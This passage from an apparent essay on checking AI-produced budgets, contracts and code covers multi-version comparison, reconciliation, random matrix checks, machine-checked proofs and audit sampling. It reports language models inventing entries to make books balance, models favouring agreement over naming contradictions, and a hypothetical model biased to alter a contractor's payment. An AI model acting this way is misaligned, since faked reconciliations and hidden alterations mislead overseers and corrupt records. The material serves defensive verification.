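Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five coding agents in place of students. Coding agents are programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, that let a model write, run and correct code. Working from the original specification, the agents used 23 models and made 69 attempts in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of these, 48 passed the 200 admission tests and went on to the million-input trial.

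Here 27 of the 48 programs never failed. However, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The excess was much larger among programs in the same language, from about 17 times the expected number in Python to 155 times in Pascal.

Most of the shared failures came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The answer depends on the smallest circle that contains the points, but many versions used the circle that passes through all three, which is far too big when the points lie nearly in a line. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity about how to measure an angle, which mattered only when the angle was extremely close to the limit.

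Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

One of the 48 programs failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting this one program, and groups in which two members shared the circle mistake still failed on about 419 inputs.

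For someone looking for alterations, though, a vote discards useful information. If two of three versions carry the wrong payment, it wins the vote, even though the third version differs. If each of three independent versions has a 1 per cent chance of carrying the change, at least two will carry it about 0.03 per cent of the time, and all three 0.0001 per cent of the time. A checker should therefore investigate every difference, even when only one version differs from the rest. In both experiments, some programs never failed, so comparing all the programs would have exposed every failure.

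The counts of shared failures also somewhat overstate what a comparison would miss, because two programs that fail on the same input may produce different wrong outputs.

### How far from independence

One missile program is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Nogueira and colleagues used a broader sample of 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. They first discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. The remaining programs had, on average, a 0.88 chance of passing every test for their problem. Voting among three programs raised this to 0.90, and voting among five raised it to 0.91.

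They compared these gains with what the same programs would have gained if their failures had been independent. Groups of three achieved 0.43 of that gain, and groups of five achieved 0.44. When one model wrote all the versions, the figures fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Even the best pairing of models scored 0.97, below the 0.98 its stronger member scored alone.

Pairs of programs also seemed to fail together more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Their score for shared failures, where 0 means independence, rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge-case tests. But this kind of score grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, so part of the rise comes from the larger number of tests.

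Faulty programs often failed on different inputs for the same underlying reason, which may be the most useful result for detection. It came from reading roughly 650 of these programs by hand. For one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, most of them caused by a single mistaken approach. Comparing the programs would flag many of those faults despite the common cause, but it would also make the programs look more independent than they were. A checker who saw all the versions agree on another input could then easily trust them too much.

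### Different vendors and languages

The obvious response is to choose versions with less in common. A model from another company has had different training, and a program in another language may use a different method. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest support for this approach in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. They collected thousands of programs written by people and by 14 models for three short mathematical tasks, and measured how much less often two programs fail together than one fails alone.

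In one task, the pools of programs being compared failed on 1 input in 10,000 on average. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together 10,000 times less often than a single program fails. Pairs of human-written programs failed together 168 times less often than a single program, pairs of AI-written programs about 3,300 times less often, and pairs of one human-written and one AI-written program about 6,300 times less often. Pairing a C++ program with a Java program also reduced joint failures a great deal. In a few comparisons, pairs failed together even less often than independent programs would, because one program tended to succeed where the other failed.

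The result was less encouraging on the second task, where programs failed on average 1 time in 100,000. Pairing a human program with an AI one improved on a single program by a factor of 407, whereas independent failures would have given a factor of 100,000. Almeida and colleagues also warn that a single remaining fault can dominate the figures at such low failure rates. The human programs predate AI coding tools, so they provide a cleaner contrast than most organisations could now find.

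Ron and colleagues found much less benefit from mixing. Among the 21 programs that failed at all, 65 per cent of pairs from the same agent and 55 per cent of pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs. Identical failures also occurred between all three languages. In Nogueira and colleagues' data, using different models raised the share of the possible gain for groups of three from 0.27 to 0.44. Using different languages raised it to the same level from 0.37, and using different prompts raised it only from 0.41.

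Evidence from outside programming is also mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compared five models' answers to 500 prompts involving calculations, which are closer to a budget. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was unusually different from the other models, had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54 with most of them.

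The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models shared more errors, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The difference may come from the tasks. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and the questions that strong models still get wrong may be those with one very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. A program can go wrong in many more ways. For code, I would give more weight to the coding result from Nogueira and colleagues, but neither study included the strongest current models.

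Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose a second model without relying on the vendor's name. They measured how similar 38 models' writing is in structure by compressing their answers to ordinary open-ended prompts, since texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. Pairs of models that differed more shared fewer wrong answers on ten other benchmarks. Excess agreement, where 0 is chance, fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs agreed more than chance would predict.

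On this evidence, using a second vendor is useful, and much more so than rewording the prompt, which helps very little. Using a second language falls somewhere between, helping a lot on a few small tasks and little elsewhere. None of these methods justifies multiplying the two probabilities as if the versions were independent.

All three fail when the versions share a specification. The thread *N-version programming moves the goal posts* (2026), on a system-safety mailing list, began with five implementations of one 23,000-line specification, in five languages, and the observation that the problem of correctness had moved from the code to the specification. If that specification contains an altered figure, all five programs will include it. Martyn, writing in the thread, also worries that models may resemble people who were taught alike and so make the same oversights.

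### Deliberate changes

All these experiments measured accidental faults. Nobody had trained a model to make a particular change, so the measured correlations do not tell us how often a second version would repeat a deliberate alteration. That depends mainly on where the alteration came from:

| Source of the alteration | Same model, run again | Another vendor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited the finished artifact | Exposed | Exposed |
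| The first model's training or private instructions favour it | Probably missed | Exposed, unless the second model has the same tendency |
| The shared request or source data contains it | Missed | Missed |

If somebody edited the artifact by hand, comparison could work better than the experiments suggest, because there is no reason for a new version to repeat the edit. If the model itself favours the contractor, the choice of vendor matters far more than it did for accidental faults. Another company's model should produce the right amount if it doesn't share that bias, even if the two models share many ordinary mistakes.

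Code poses a further difficulty because a faulty program may behave correctly on nearly every input. One of the students' programs in 1986 failed on only two of the million inputs. A random test of 200 inputs would find that fault about once in 2,500 attempts. If a change affects one input in ten million, even a million random tests have only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting it. Two versions may therefore agree on every test even though only one is sound. Budgets and contracts do not have this problem because all their values are written out.

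Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that versions fail independently when the required failure rates are extremely low. Any feasible test would produce too few failures to show whether they coincide.

Testers can improve on random inputs by including boundary values and the real records that the program will process. The council would therefore run both tax programs on the records of its actual households. It can also keep the second program running after the first goes into use, as on the A310, and hold back any bill on which the two differ. The council can then catch an altered bill before sending it, even if the input that triggers the alteration is rare, as long as the second program does not contain the same change.

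## Totals, cross-references and proved properties

A checker without an original or a second version can still use reconciliation, which tests whether figures that should agree do agree. For example, the 200 parks lines in a budget should add up to the $10 million that the council voted for parks. Software can test thousands of such relations in seconds, but it can only catch alterations that break a relation somebody thought to test.

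### Reconciliation in accounts

Double-entry bookkeeping, which Italian merchants were using by the 14th century, records every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. For example, paying a contractor $40,000 adds a $40,000 debit to the repairs account and a $40,000 credit to the cash account. Total debits must therefore equal total credits. If someone changes only one of the two entries, the totals differ by the amount of the change.

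The difference can also help locate a mistake. Swapping two neighbouring digits changes a number by a multiple of nine, so a difference of $180 might come from $2,310 entered as $2,130.

Double-entry bookkeeping misses any change that affects total debits and total credits equally. WorldCom's books still balanced after it moved expenses into asset accounts, because each transfer credited the expense account and debited the asset account by the same sum.

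Control totals catch some of what double entry misses. Before entering a batch of payments, a clerk can note the sum of the amounts, the number of payments and the sum of the suppliers' account numbers. The last figure means nothing in itself, but it changes if someone replaces one supplier with another.

| Change to the batch | Sum of amounts | Number of payments | Sum of supplier numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
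| $40,000 becomes $90,000 | Differs | Same | Same |
| Payment goes to another supplier | Same | Same | Differs |
| One payment disappears | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| "Repairs" becomes "consultancy" | Same | Same | Same |

These totals have to come from outside the artifact. If the AI system that wrote the budget also wrote the totals, or a spreadsheet formula recalculated them, the parks total will be $10,050,000 and agree with the wrong amount. Adding up the columns would then check only the arithmetic.

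The most detailed form of reconciliation matches individual entries to source records. In a bank reconciliation, a clerk pairs each payment in the ledger with a line on the bank statement and tries to explain any unmatched entries, such as an uncashed cheque. Many firms pay an invoice only if it agrees with both the purchase order and the delivery note. The council could match each budget line to a department's written request, which would identify the $90,000 line directly. Matching works because different people produced the records, and it fails if the records are false in the same way.

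### A table with row and column totals

Suppose the council also has a table of planned spending for 100 departments in each of 12 months. It has 1,200 cells, and the council approved a total for every department and every month beforehand. Someone then raises the parks figure for March by $50,000. This extract, in thousands of dollars, treats three departments and three months as if they were the whole table:

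| | January | February | March | Sum of cells | Approved total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Libraries | 300 | 310 | 305 | 915 | 915 |
| Parks | 200 | 210 | **270** | **680** | **630** |
| Roads | 500 | 480 | 520 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Sum of cells | 1,000 | 1,000 | **1,095** | 3,095 | |
| Approved total | 1,000 | 1,000 | **1,045** | | 3,045 |

The entries in the parks row and in the March column each add up to 50 more than the stated total, and every other row and column matches its total. The altered cell is therefore where the parks row and March column cross. In the full table, software would compare 112 sums with their totals and leave the checker one cell to examine.

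Altering two cells in different rows and columns makes two row totals and two column totals wrong, and those rows and columns cross at four cells. If one change was $50,000 and the other $8,000, the checker can match each row to its column by the size of the error. If both were $50,000, the checker has to look at all four cells.

The 112 totals provide only 111 independent constraints. The row totals and the column totals both add up to the same grand total, so any one total follows from the other 111. That leaves 1,200 − 111 = 1,089 cells free to vary. Someone could fill in 11 months for 99 departments with any figures, and the totals would determine the remaining 111 cells. Any change to a single cell shows up in the totals, but a vast number of different tables would satisfy all of them.

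A change that leaves every total intact must alter at least four cells, because each affected row and column needs at least two changes that cancel. Matching the cells to source records would therefore give the checker at least four chances to find the alteration instead of one. Adding totals for each quarter or type of spending would further limit which changes leave the totals intact. With 1,200 independent totals, the checker could calculate every cell, which would be as good as having the trusted original.

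### Freivalds' random check

Row and column totals are fixed sums, so repeating the check will never catch changes that cancel out in them. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that uses random sums instead. It applies to matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third.

Suppose table A lists the hours per month that each of the 100 departments needs from each grade of staff, and table B lists the hourly pay for each grade in each of the 12 months. Their product, table C, gives each department's wage bill for each month. To find one cell of C, software multiplies the department's hours in each grade by that month's rate for the grade and adds up the results. Freivalds' method checks C without recalculating it:

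1. Toss a coin for each column of C. Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and call this list *r*.
2. Multiply B by *r*, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by *r*. For each department, this adds up the months that came up heads.
4. Compare the two lists of 100 numbers. If C is correct, they are identical, because A × (B × *r*) = (A × B) × *r*.

If C has a single wrong cell, the lists differ whenever that cell's month came up heads, which happens half the time. With several wrong cells, the chance of missing them all is still at most one half. This is because, once the coins for all the other months have landed, the coin for any wrong cell's month decides whether that cell's error goes into its row's sum. The row's total error therefore differs between heads and tails, so the row can match the correct figure for at most one of the two outcomes.

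Each further round with new coin flips at least halves the chance of a miss. After 20 rounds, that chance is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A mismatch identifies the department's row, but not the month.

The council would simply recalculate a table this small, but the check avoids a lot of work on large ones. Multiplying two tables of 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns by the ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications. One round of the check takes about 300 million, so 20 rounds take less than 1 per cent as many as repeating the calculation.

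An ordinary row total is the same sum with every month included, as if every coin had come up heads. If two errors in a row cancel, the total is still correct, but half of all random draws include only one of the two errors and expose it. The checker should toss the coins only after the table is final, so that nobody preparing it can know which months the check will include.

The check establishes only that C follows from A and B, so a wrong pay rate in B leads to a wrong wage bill that passes every round. Rounded figures also need a tolerance, which has the usual drawbacks. Most lines in a budget are not the product of two tables, so the method is useful mainly for large calculations such as forecasts and simulations.

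### Contracts and code

Contracts contain few totals but many internal references. A definition gives a term such as "Net Revenue" a fixed meaning, and a clause may apply "subject to clause 14.3". Software can check that every defined term has exactly one definition, that every reference leads to an existing clause, and that a fee stated in two places is the same in both.

| Invented change to a contract | Relation it breaks | Flagged? |
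|---|---|---|
| Clause 14 disappears, but clause 9 still refers to it | Cross-reference | Yes |
| "Net Revenue" becomes "Adjusted Revenue", which has no definition | Defined term | Yes |
| The fee becomes $90,000 in clause 5 but stays $40,000 in the schedule | Agreement between two clauses | Yes |
| A reference to clause 14.3 becomes 14.2, which also exists | None | No |
| "Including" becomes "excluding" | None | No |
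| The only statement of the payment period changes from 30 days to 60 | None | No |

The last three changes could each matter more than the first three. Software can make the wrong reference easier to notice by printing the heading of clause 14.2 beside it, but someone still has to read the heading.

In code, the counterpart of a cross-reference check is a *type check*. The compiler checks that each part of the program produces the kind of value expected there, such as a number, a piece of text or a yes-or-no answer, and rejects the program if one doesn't. How much this catches depends on the language. In the 2003 attempt to insert a backdoor into Linux, `uid = 0` stood where the program needed a yes-or-no answer. C accepts a number there, so the code compiled. A Rust compiler would have rejected the line because Rust does not accept an assignment as a condition.

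Rust's type check didn't catch the wrong block size in Bun, because 64 and 2,048 are both whole numbers. An assertion that the list could hold at least eight million file names would have caught it, but a programmer who thought to write that assertion would probably have already noticed the placeholder.

Programs depend on many unwritten rules. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with these rules, and notes that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a program that lets managers approve their own expenses doesn't crash or mix up its types. The researchers tried four ways of finding logic bugs with language models, and the simplest ones worked best.

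### Machine-checked proof

An assertion tests a property only on the inputs the program receives, but a *machine-checked proof* can establish it for every possible input. Someone first writes a *specification*, an exact mathematical statement of the property. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program satisfies the specification, and a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Because the kernel rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, people don't have to trust the author or read the proof, however long it is.

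Until recently such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The researchers started with existing *fuzz tests*, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. They turned the expected result of each test into a formal statement about all inputs. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the Rocq proof system checked them.

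The proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Given any input under 64 megabytes, each program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proofs rule out even rare faults of these kinds, which random tests can easily miss.

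The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. While trying to write them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, and prepared fixes. So a failed proof attempt is useful too, because it can lead the checker to the line that breaks the property.

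The guarantee applies to a model in which each program runs one task at a time on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. As EconoTimes notes, the proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. Most of the alterations described so far would not affect a proof of this kind. The missing equals sign in Linux would not have crashed anything, and a tax program can overcharge one household and still finish normally.

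A stronger specification rules out more alterations. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. That proof would fail for an altered version that ran smoothly but violated the standard.

In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published proofs about libsignal, the main software library behind the messaging app Signal. The proved properties include authentication, which means that users are communicating with the people they think they are, and forward secrecy, which protects old messages if someone later steals the keys (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). The researchers' AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, consisting of specifications and a mathematical description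 of the processor's instructions.

At 500 lines an hour, someone could read the 26,000 lines in 52 hours, while reading the proofs would take 13,000 hours. Formal definitions are harder to read than ordinary code, so 52 hours is optimistic, but the task is possible. The proofs also apply to the finished machine code, so they rule out any addition by a compiler like Thompson's that would break one of the properties.

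### What a proof leaves out

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only the model and specification it uses. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with writing both, but the point is sound. They argue that as AI models make proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions.

A program can pass verification without any check that its answer is right. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examined programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against conditions written into it. Conditions about the result go in an `ensures` clause. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method that solves short programming tasks by way of Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs for one benchmark, but 94.7 per cent of the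 accepted programs had no `ensures` clause. The verifier had confirmed, for example, that these programs would finish, but not that they would produce the right answer. Only 1.9 per cent had a condition that referred to a separately written specification.

This is mostly a problem with how people report such results. None of the examples in the published method required conditions on the result, and a condition can be meaningful without referring to a separate document. But a requester told that 99 per cent of the code passed verification would probably assume much more than the verifier had established.

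Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program that lacks such a reference, but 11.5 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of tasks, and 14.8 per cent did on another. One likely reason is that some specifications are too weak. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets that specification, so the proof succeeds even though the answer is wrong.

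A checker can test whether a specification is too weak by trying it on answers known to be wrong. If the specification accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7, it needs another condition. This applies the planted-change method to the specification, and the VeriContest benchmark already does it.

Proofs also depend on software that they do not cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports on fuzz tests of a version of zlib that had been verified in the proof language Lean. The tests found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The fault was in the software that runs Lean programs, the Lean runtime, which the proof did not cover. Proofs about finished machine code narrow this gap, but they still depend on an accurate description of the processor and the operating system.

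### Errors inserted into company accounts

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) measured how many errors a realistic set of relations can catch in company accounts. It used the balance sheets, income statements and cash-flow statements of 43 large American companies to make 1,942 altered copies, each with one wrong figure, usually off by between 0.5 and 20 per cent. A simple program tested 15 relations, such as whether assets equalled liabilities plus equity and whether net income was the same in two statements. The program detected 52.8 per cent of the errors and raised no false alarms.

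| Type of inserted error | Detection rate |
|---|---:|
| Figures that should match between statements | 100% |
| One figure changed by a set percentage | 32% |
| Items that should add up to a total | 31% |
| Figures that should agree from one year to the next | 14% |

With nearly exact matching, the program detected errors under 1 per cent about as often as errors of 20 per cent, because detection depended only on whether the wrong figure appeared in one of its 15 relations. When Panda allowed differences of up to 5 per cent, this advantage disappeared and the detection rate fell to 21.5 per cent.

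A broken relation is evidence of a problem only if the relation holds in sound accounts. Panda extended the list of relations to 30, and the program then detected every error but also flagged every sound set of accounts. The statements were simplified and omitted some items, so several of the new relations did not hold even in the originals. For example, spending on equipment is only part of the cash that a company invests, and comparing it with the total produced differences of more than 1,000 per cent.

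Panda tested 14 language models on 43 sound and 62 altered sets of accounts, with a checklist of relations to examine. Nine of the models wrongly flagged between 95 and 100 per cent of the sound accounts. GPT-4.1 flagged 41 of the 43, although its arithmetic was right in 39 of those cases. For instance, it added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to $18.2 billion and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion, but the difference consisted of assets that the simplified statement did not list.

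The checklist probably encouraged the false alarms, since it gave simplified relations without warning that items might be missing. A better prompt might reduce false alarms considerably. Even with the original prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 detected all 62 errors with no false alarms, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged everything. Panda does not treat the results as a general ranking of the models.

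Sonnet 4's perfect score came partly from formatting. Changing $532 million by 0.5 per cent gives $534.66 million, which looks odd in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the inserted figures, the detection rate fell from 100 to 79 per cent, still without false alarms. The 79 per cent rate is the better estimate for real accounts. Because the test included only 43 sound sets of accounts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8 per cent.

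### Entries that make the books balance

A failed reconciliation puts pressure on whoever is preparing the accounts, and they can make it pass without correcting the mistake. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes AccountingBench, a 2025 benchmark in which the company Penrose had language models close a real business's books using a year of its financial data. Penrose found that when some models could not get the accounts to match the bank balance, they invented entries or brought in unrelated transactions to close the gap.

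Inventing a small entry to make the control total agree is worse than leaving the difference unresolved, because it makes the accounts less accurate and removes the difference that would have led someone to investigate. A firm can reduce the risk by not letting the system that prepares the accounts settle its own differences. It can also have a person read every adjusting entry, since there are usually far fewer of these than ordinary transactions.

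Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, measured a related effect under controlled conditions. They gave six models bundles of synthetic invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents, and asked for a balance sheet. The best model, GPT-5, got the balance sheet exactly right in 46 per cent of the 480 cases where the documents were consistent. In another 230 cases the researchers had planted a contradiction, and the correct response was to name it instead of producing a balance sheet.

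Across all six models, 80 per cent of the attempts on contradictory documents noticed that something was wrong, and 72 per cent named the right contradiction. The rate varied greatly with the kind of contradiction:

| Planted contradiction | Correctly named |
|---|---:|
| Bank's closing balance conflicts with the listed transactions | 98% |
| Two banks' records of the same transfer disagree | 97% |
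| Invoice items, tax and total do not add up | 60% |
| Tax follows the rules of the wrong place | 37% |
| Tax claim lacks support from the supplier's documents | 23% |

Ordinary software would catch every invoice that did not add up, so it makes little sense to leave that check to a model that misses 40 per cent of them. But finding the tax contradictions requires reading the documents and knowing which rule applies.

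The researchers then used software to help some models with reconciliation. It recalculated the balance sheet from each model's own entries, listed the differences from the submitted version, and let the model revise once. For three models, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the same models became worse at naming contradictions, with the rate falling by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

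Tumpati and colleagues suggest that the list of differences steered the models towards making the figures agree instead of checking whether the documents conflicted. This part of the test had only 23 contradictory cases, so the 13-point fall could be due to chance, but the 52-point fall is hard to dismiss. The models were also well behind the best available by late 2026. Even so, a council that uses a model for this work would do well to have it look for contradictions in the documents before showing it the differences in the totals.

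### Frauds that came to light

The largest collection of evidence from practice comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases, from 143 countries and territories, in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of the cases. In the 2024 edition, tips also uncovered 43 per cent, while account reconciliation uncovered 5 per cent and external audit 3 per cent.

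These low figures are shares of the frauds that somebody discovered. A detection rate is a share of all the frauds that a check could have found, so the figures do not show that reconciliation misses 95 per cent of frauds. Suppose people discovered 400 out of 1,000 frauds, 20 of them through reconciliation. Reconciliation would account for 5 per cent of the discoveries, but its detection rate would be 2 per cent if it had covered the records in all 1,000 cases and 50 per cent if it had covered them in only 40.

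Credit for detecting a fraud goes to the method that exposed it first. A colleague's tip in March may come before a reconciliation in April that would also have found the fraud. A reconciliation that catches a false entry on the day someone makes it, or deters them from trying, may never produce a case to count. The ACFE does find that organisations with anti-fraud controls have lower losses and discover frauds sooner, but those organisations may differ in other ways too.

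The share for tips may not apply to AI-generated work. A tip usually comes from an employee, customer or supplier who noticed something while dealing with the person responsible. If a model writes a 10,000-line budget overnight, there may be no such witness, and the council would then have to rely more on checks of the budget itself.

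## Checking a random sample

Software can't check some lines in a budget because there is no total or source record to compare them with, so a person has to look into each one. At five minutes a line, checking all 10,000 lines would take about 830 hours. A checker with 25 hours can cover 300 lines. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes an altered line depends mostly on how many lines were altered.

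### The chance of drawing an altered line

Suppose a budget has *N* lines, *d* of them altered, and the checker draws *n* different lines at random. The chance that the first line is sound is (*N* − *d*)/*N*. One sound line has now gone, so the chance for the second is (*N* − *d* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. Multiplying the *n* fractions gives the chance of missing every altered line, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of drawing at least one:

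1 − (*N* − *d*)/*N* × (*N* − *d* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *d* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)

If only one line is altered, the top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the next, and the expression reduces to *n*/*N*. A sample of 300 lines out of 10,000 therefore has a 3 per cent chance of including the altered line, and reaching a 95 per cent chance requires sampling 9,500 lines.

| Altered lines in 10,000 | Lines needed for a 95% chance of drawing one | Chance with 300 lines |
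|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9,500 | 3% |
| 10 | 2,588 | 26% |
| 100 | 294 | 95% |
| 500 | 59 | Over 99.9% |

The last three sample sizes also appear in the IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), an international standard for inspecting shipments of plants for pests. Aslam, Popa and Rivest give a formula simple enough for a pocket calculator in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*. For *N* lines, *d* of them altered, and a confidence level *c*, the sample size is (*N* − (*d* − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*d*)), rounded up. With 10,000 lines, ten of them altered, and 95 per cent confidence, this is 9,995.5 × 0.25887, which rounds up to 2,588.

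An even simpler guide is the *rule of three*, which is to draw enough lines to expect three altered ones among them. If 1 per cent of lines are altered, that means drawing 300 lines, however long the budget is. The exact sample sizes in the IPPC standard barely change either, rising from 294 for 10,000 items to 298 for 200,000 or more.

This is only true when the altered *share* stays the same. If only one line is altered, the sample has to grow in proportion to the artifact's length, from 9,500 lines in 10,000 to 950,000 in a million. Sampling therefore works well for finding widespread changes but is almost useless for finding a single altered line. Aslam and colleagues, writing about elections, note that officials would have to test everything to determine whether any fraud at all occurred.

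Random sampling can still uncover a single alteration if other artifacts contain similar ones. Suppose an AI system writes budgets for 100 councils and alters one line in each. A council that samples 300 lines of its budget will probably miss the altered line. But if all 100 councils do this and share their results, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one sample will include an altered line.

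### Discovery sampling and strata

Auditors use *discovery sampling* when they expect a fault to be rare and want to find at least one example if it is more common than they can accept. According to AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition*, the sample size depends on the lowest unacceptable error rate, the confidence level and the number of items. An auditor who can't accept an error rate of 1 per cent draws 294 lines from the budget. If all are sound, the auditor concludes that the rate is probably below 1 per cent, and if any are wrong, the auditor usually investigates more widely. The method helps the auditor choose a sample size, but it does not improve the odds of finding a single altered line.

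Dividing the lines into groups, or *strata*, can improve random sampling. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, auditors check every item they consider too risky to leave to sampling, such as one large enough to distort the accounts by itself. They may then divide the rest into groups of similar items and sample each group.

Suppose 500 of the budget's lines are payments to outside contractors, who have the most to gain from an alteration. The checker could draw 250 of those and 50 of the other 9,500. For the same amount of work, the chance of drawing the altered repair payment rises from 3 to 50 per cent, while the chance of drawing an altered line elsewhere falls to about 0.5 per cent.

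Reading a few whole sections is often easier than picking lines from all over a document, and the IPPC describes this *cluster sampling* as often the most practical method. It can be a poor choice when alterations are concentrated. If 50 altered lines are all in the parks department, 400 lines drawn at random from the whole budget have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. Reading two randomly chosen departments in full also covers 400 lines, but has only a 4 per cent chance of including parks.

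### Sampling by value

Auditors often care more about money than about the number of lines. A European Commission guideline describes *monetary-unit sampling*, in which every unit of money has the same chance of selection, so larger items are more likely to be chosen. For the council's budget, software would list the 500 million dollars in the order of the budget lines and pick dollars at random. The checker would then examine the line that each chosen dollar belongs to.

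A $5 million line contains 1 per cent of the money, so each draw has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. The chance that *n* draws all miss it is 0.99 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5 per cent at 299 draws. An ordinary random sample of 299 lines would have only a 3 per cent chance of including that line.

The method is much less help in finding the altered repair payment. The payment is $90,000, or 0.018 per cent of the money, so 299 draws select it about 5 per cent of the time. This is only slightly better than 3 per cent, and the improvement comes from the line being larger than average.

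Even when a sample contains no errors, the unchecked items could still be wrong. A National Academies report points out that the classical calculation of uncertainty gives zero in this case. Auditors who use monetary-unit sampling therefore keep a minimum allowance for undetected error, which GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), the handbook for audits of US federal agencies, calls *basic precision*. If 299 draws from $500 million turn up no errors, the allowance at 95 per cent confidence is about $5 million, assuming no line is overstated by more than its listed amount. The repair payment is overstated by $50,000, about a hundredth of that allowance.

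The method tends to miss understated lines, because a line's chance of selection depends on the listed amount, not the correct one. If a pension contribution of $400,000 appears as $400, its chance of selection in 299 draws falls from 21 per cent to 0.02 per cent. A payment missing from the budget cannot be selected. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a guide to one audit program, recommends the method for data in which overstatements are more likely than understatements and no item has a value of zero.

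To find omissions, auditors sample from a source other than the record they are checking. The PCAOB gives the example of sampling shipping documents to find sales that a company never recorded. The council could sample the departments' written requests and look for each one in the budget. To find a clause missing from a contract or a safety check missing from a program, the checker would sample the list of requirements.

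### Recognising an altered line

The *recognition factor* is the probability that a checker who examines an altered line notices that it is wrong. For a lone alteration, the detection rate is the share of lines checked multiplied by the recognition factor. If the recognition factor is 60 per cent, a 300-line sample from a 10,000-line artifact detects a lone alteration 1.8 per cent of the time. Checking every line detects it only 60 per cent of the time, so no sample is large enough to reach a 95 per cent detection rate.

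The PCAOB warns that auditors can fail to recognise a misstatement even if they examine every item. The IPPC lets inspectors use a larger sample to compensate for pests that may be hard to see. If 100 lines are altered and the checker recognises 60 per cent of the altered lines it examines, it needs a sample of about 490 lines instead of 294. But a larger sample can compensate only if there are several alterations to find.

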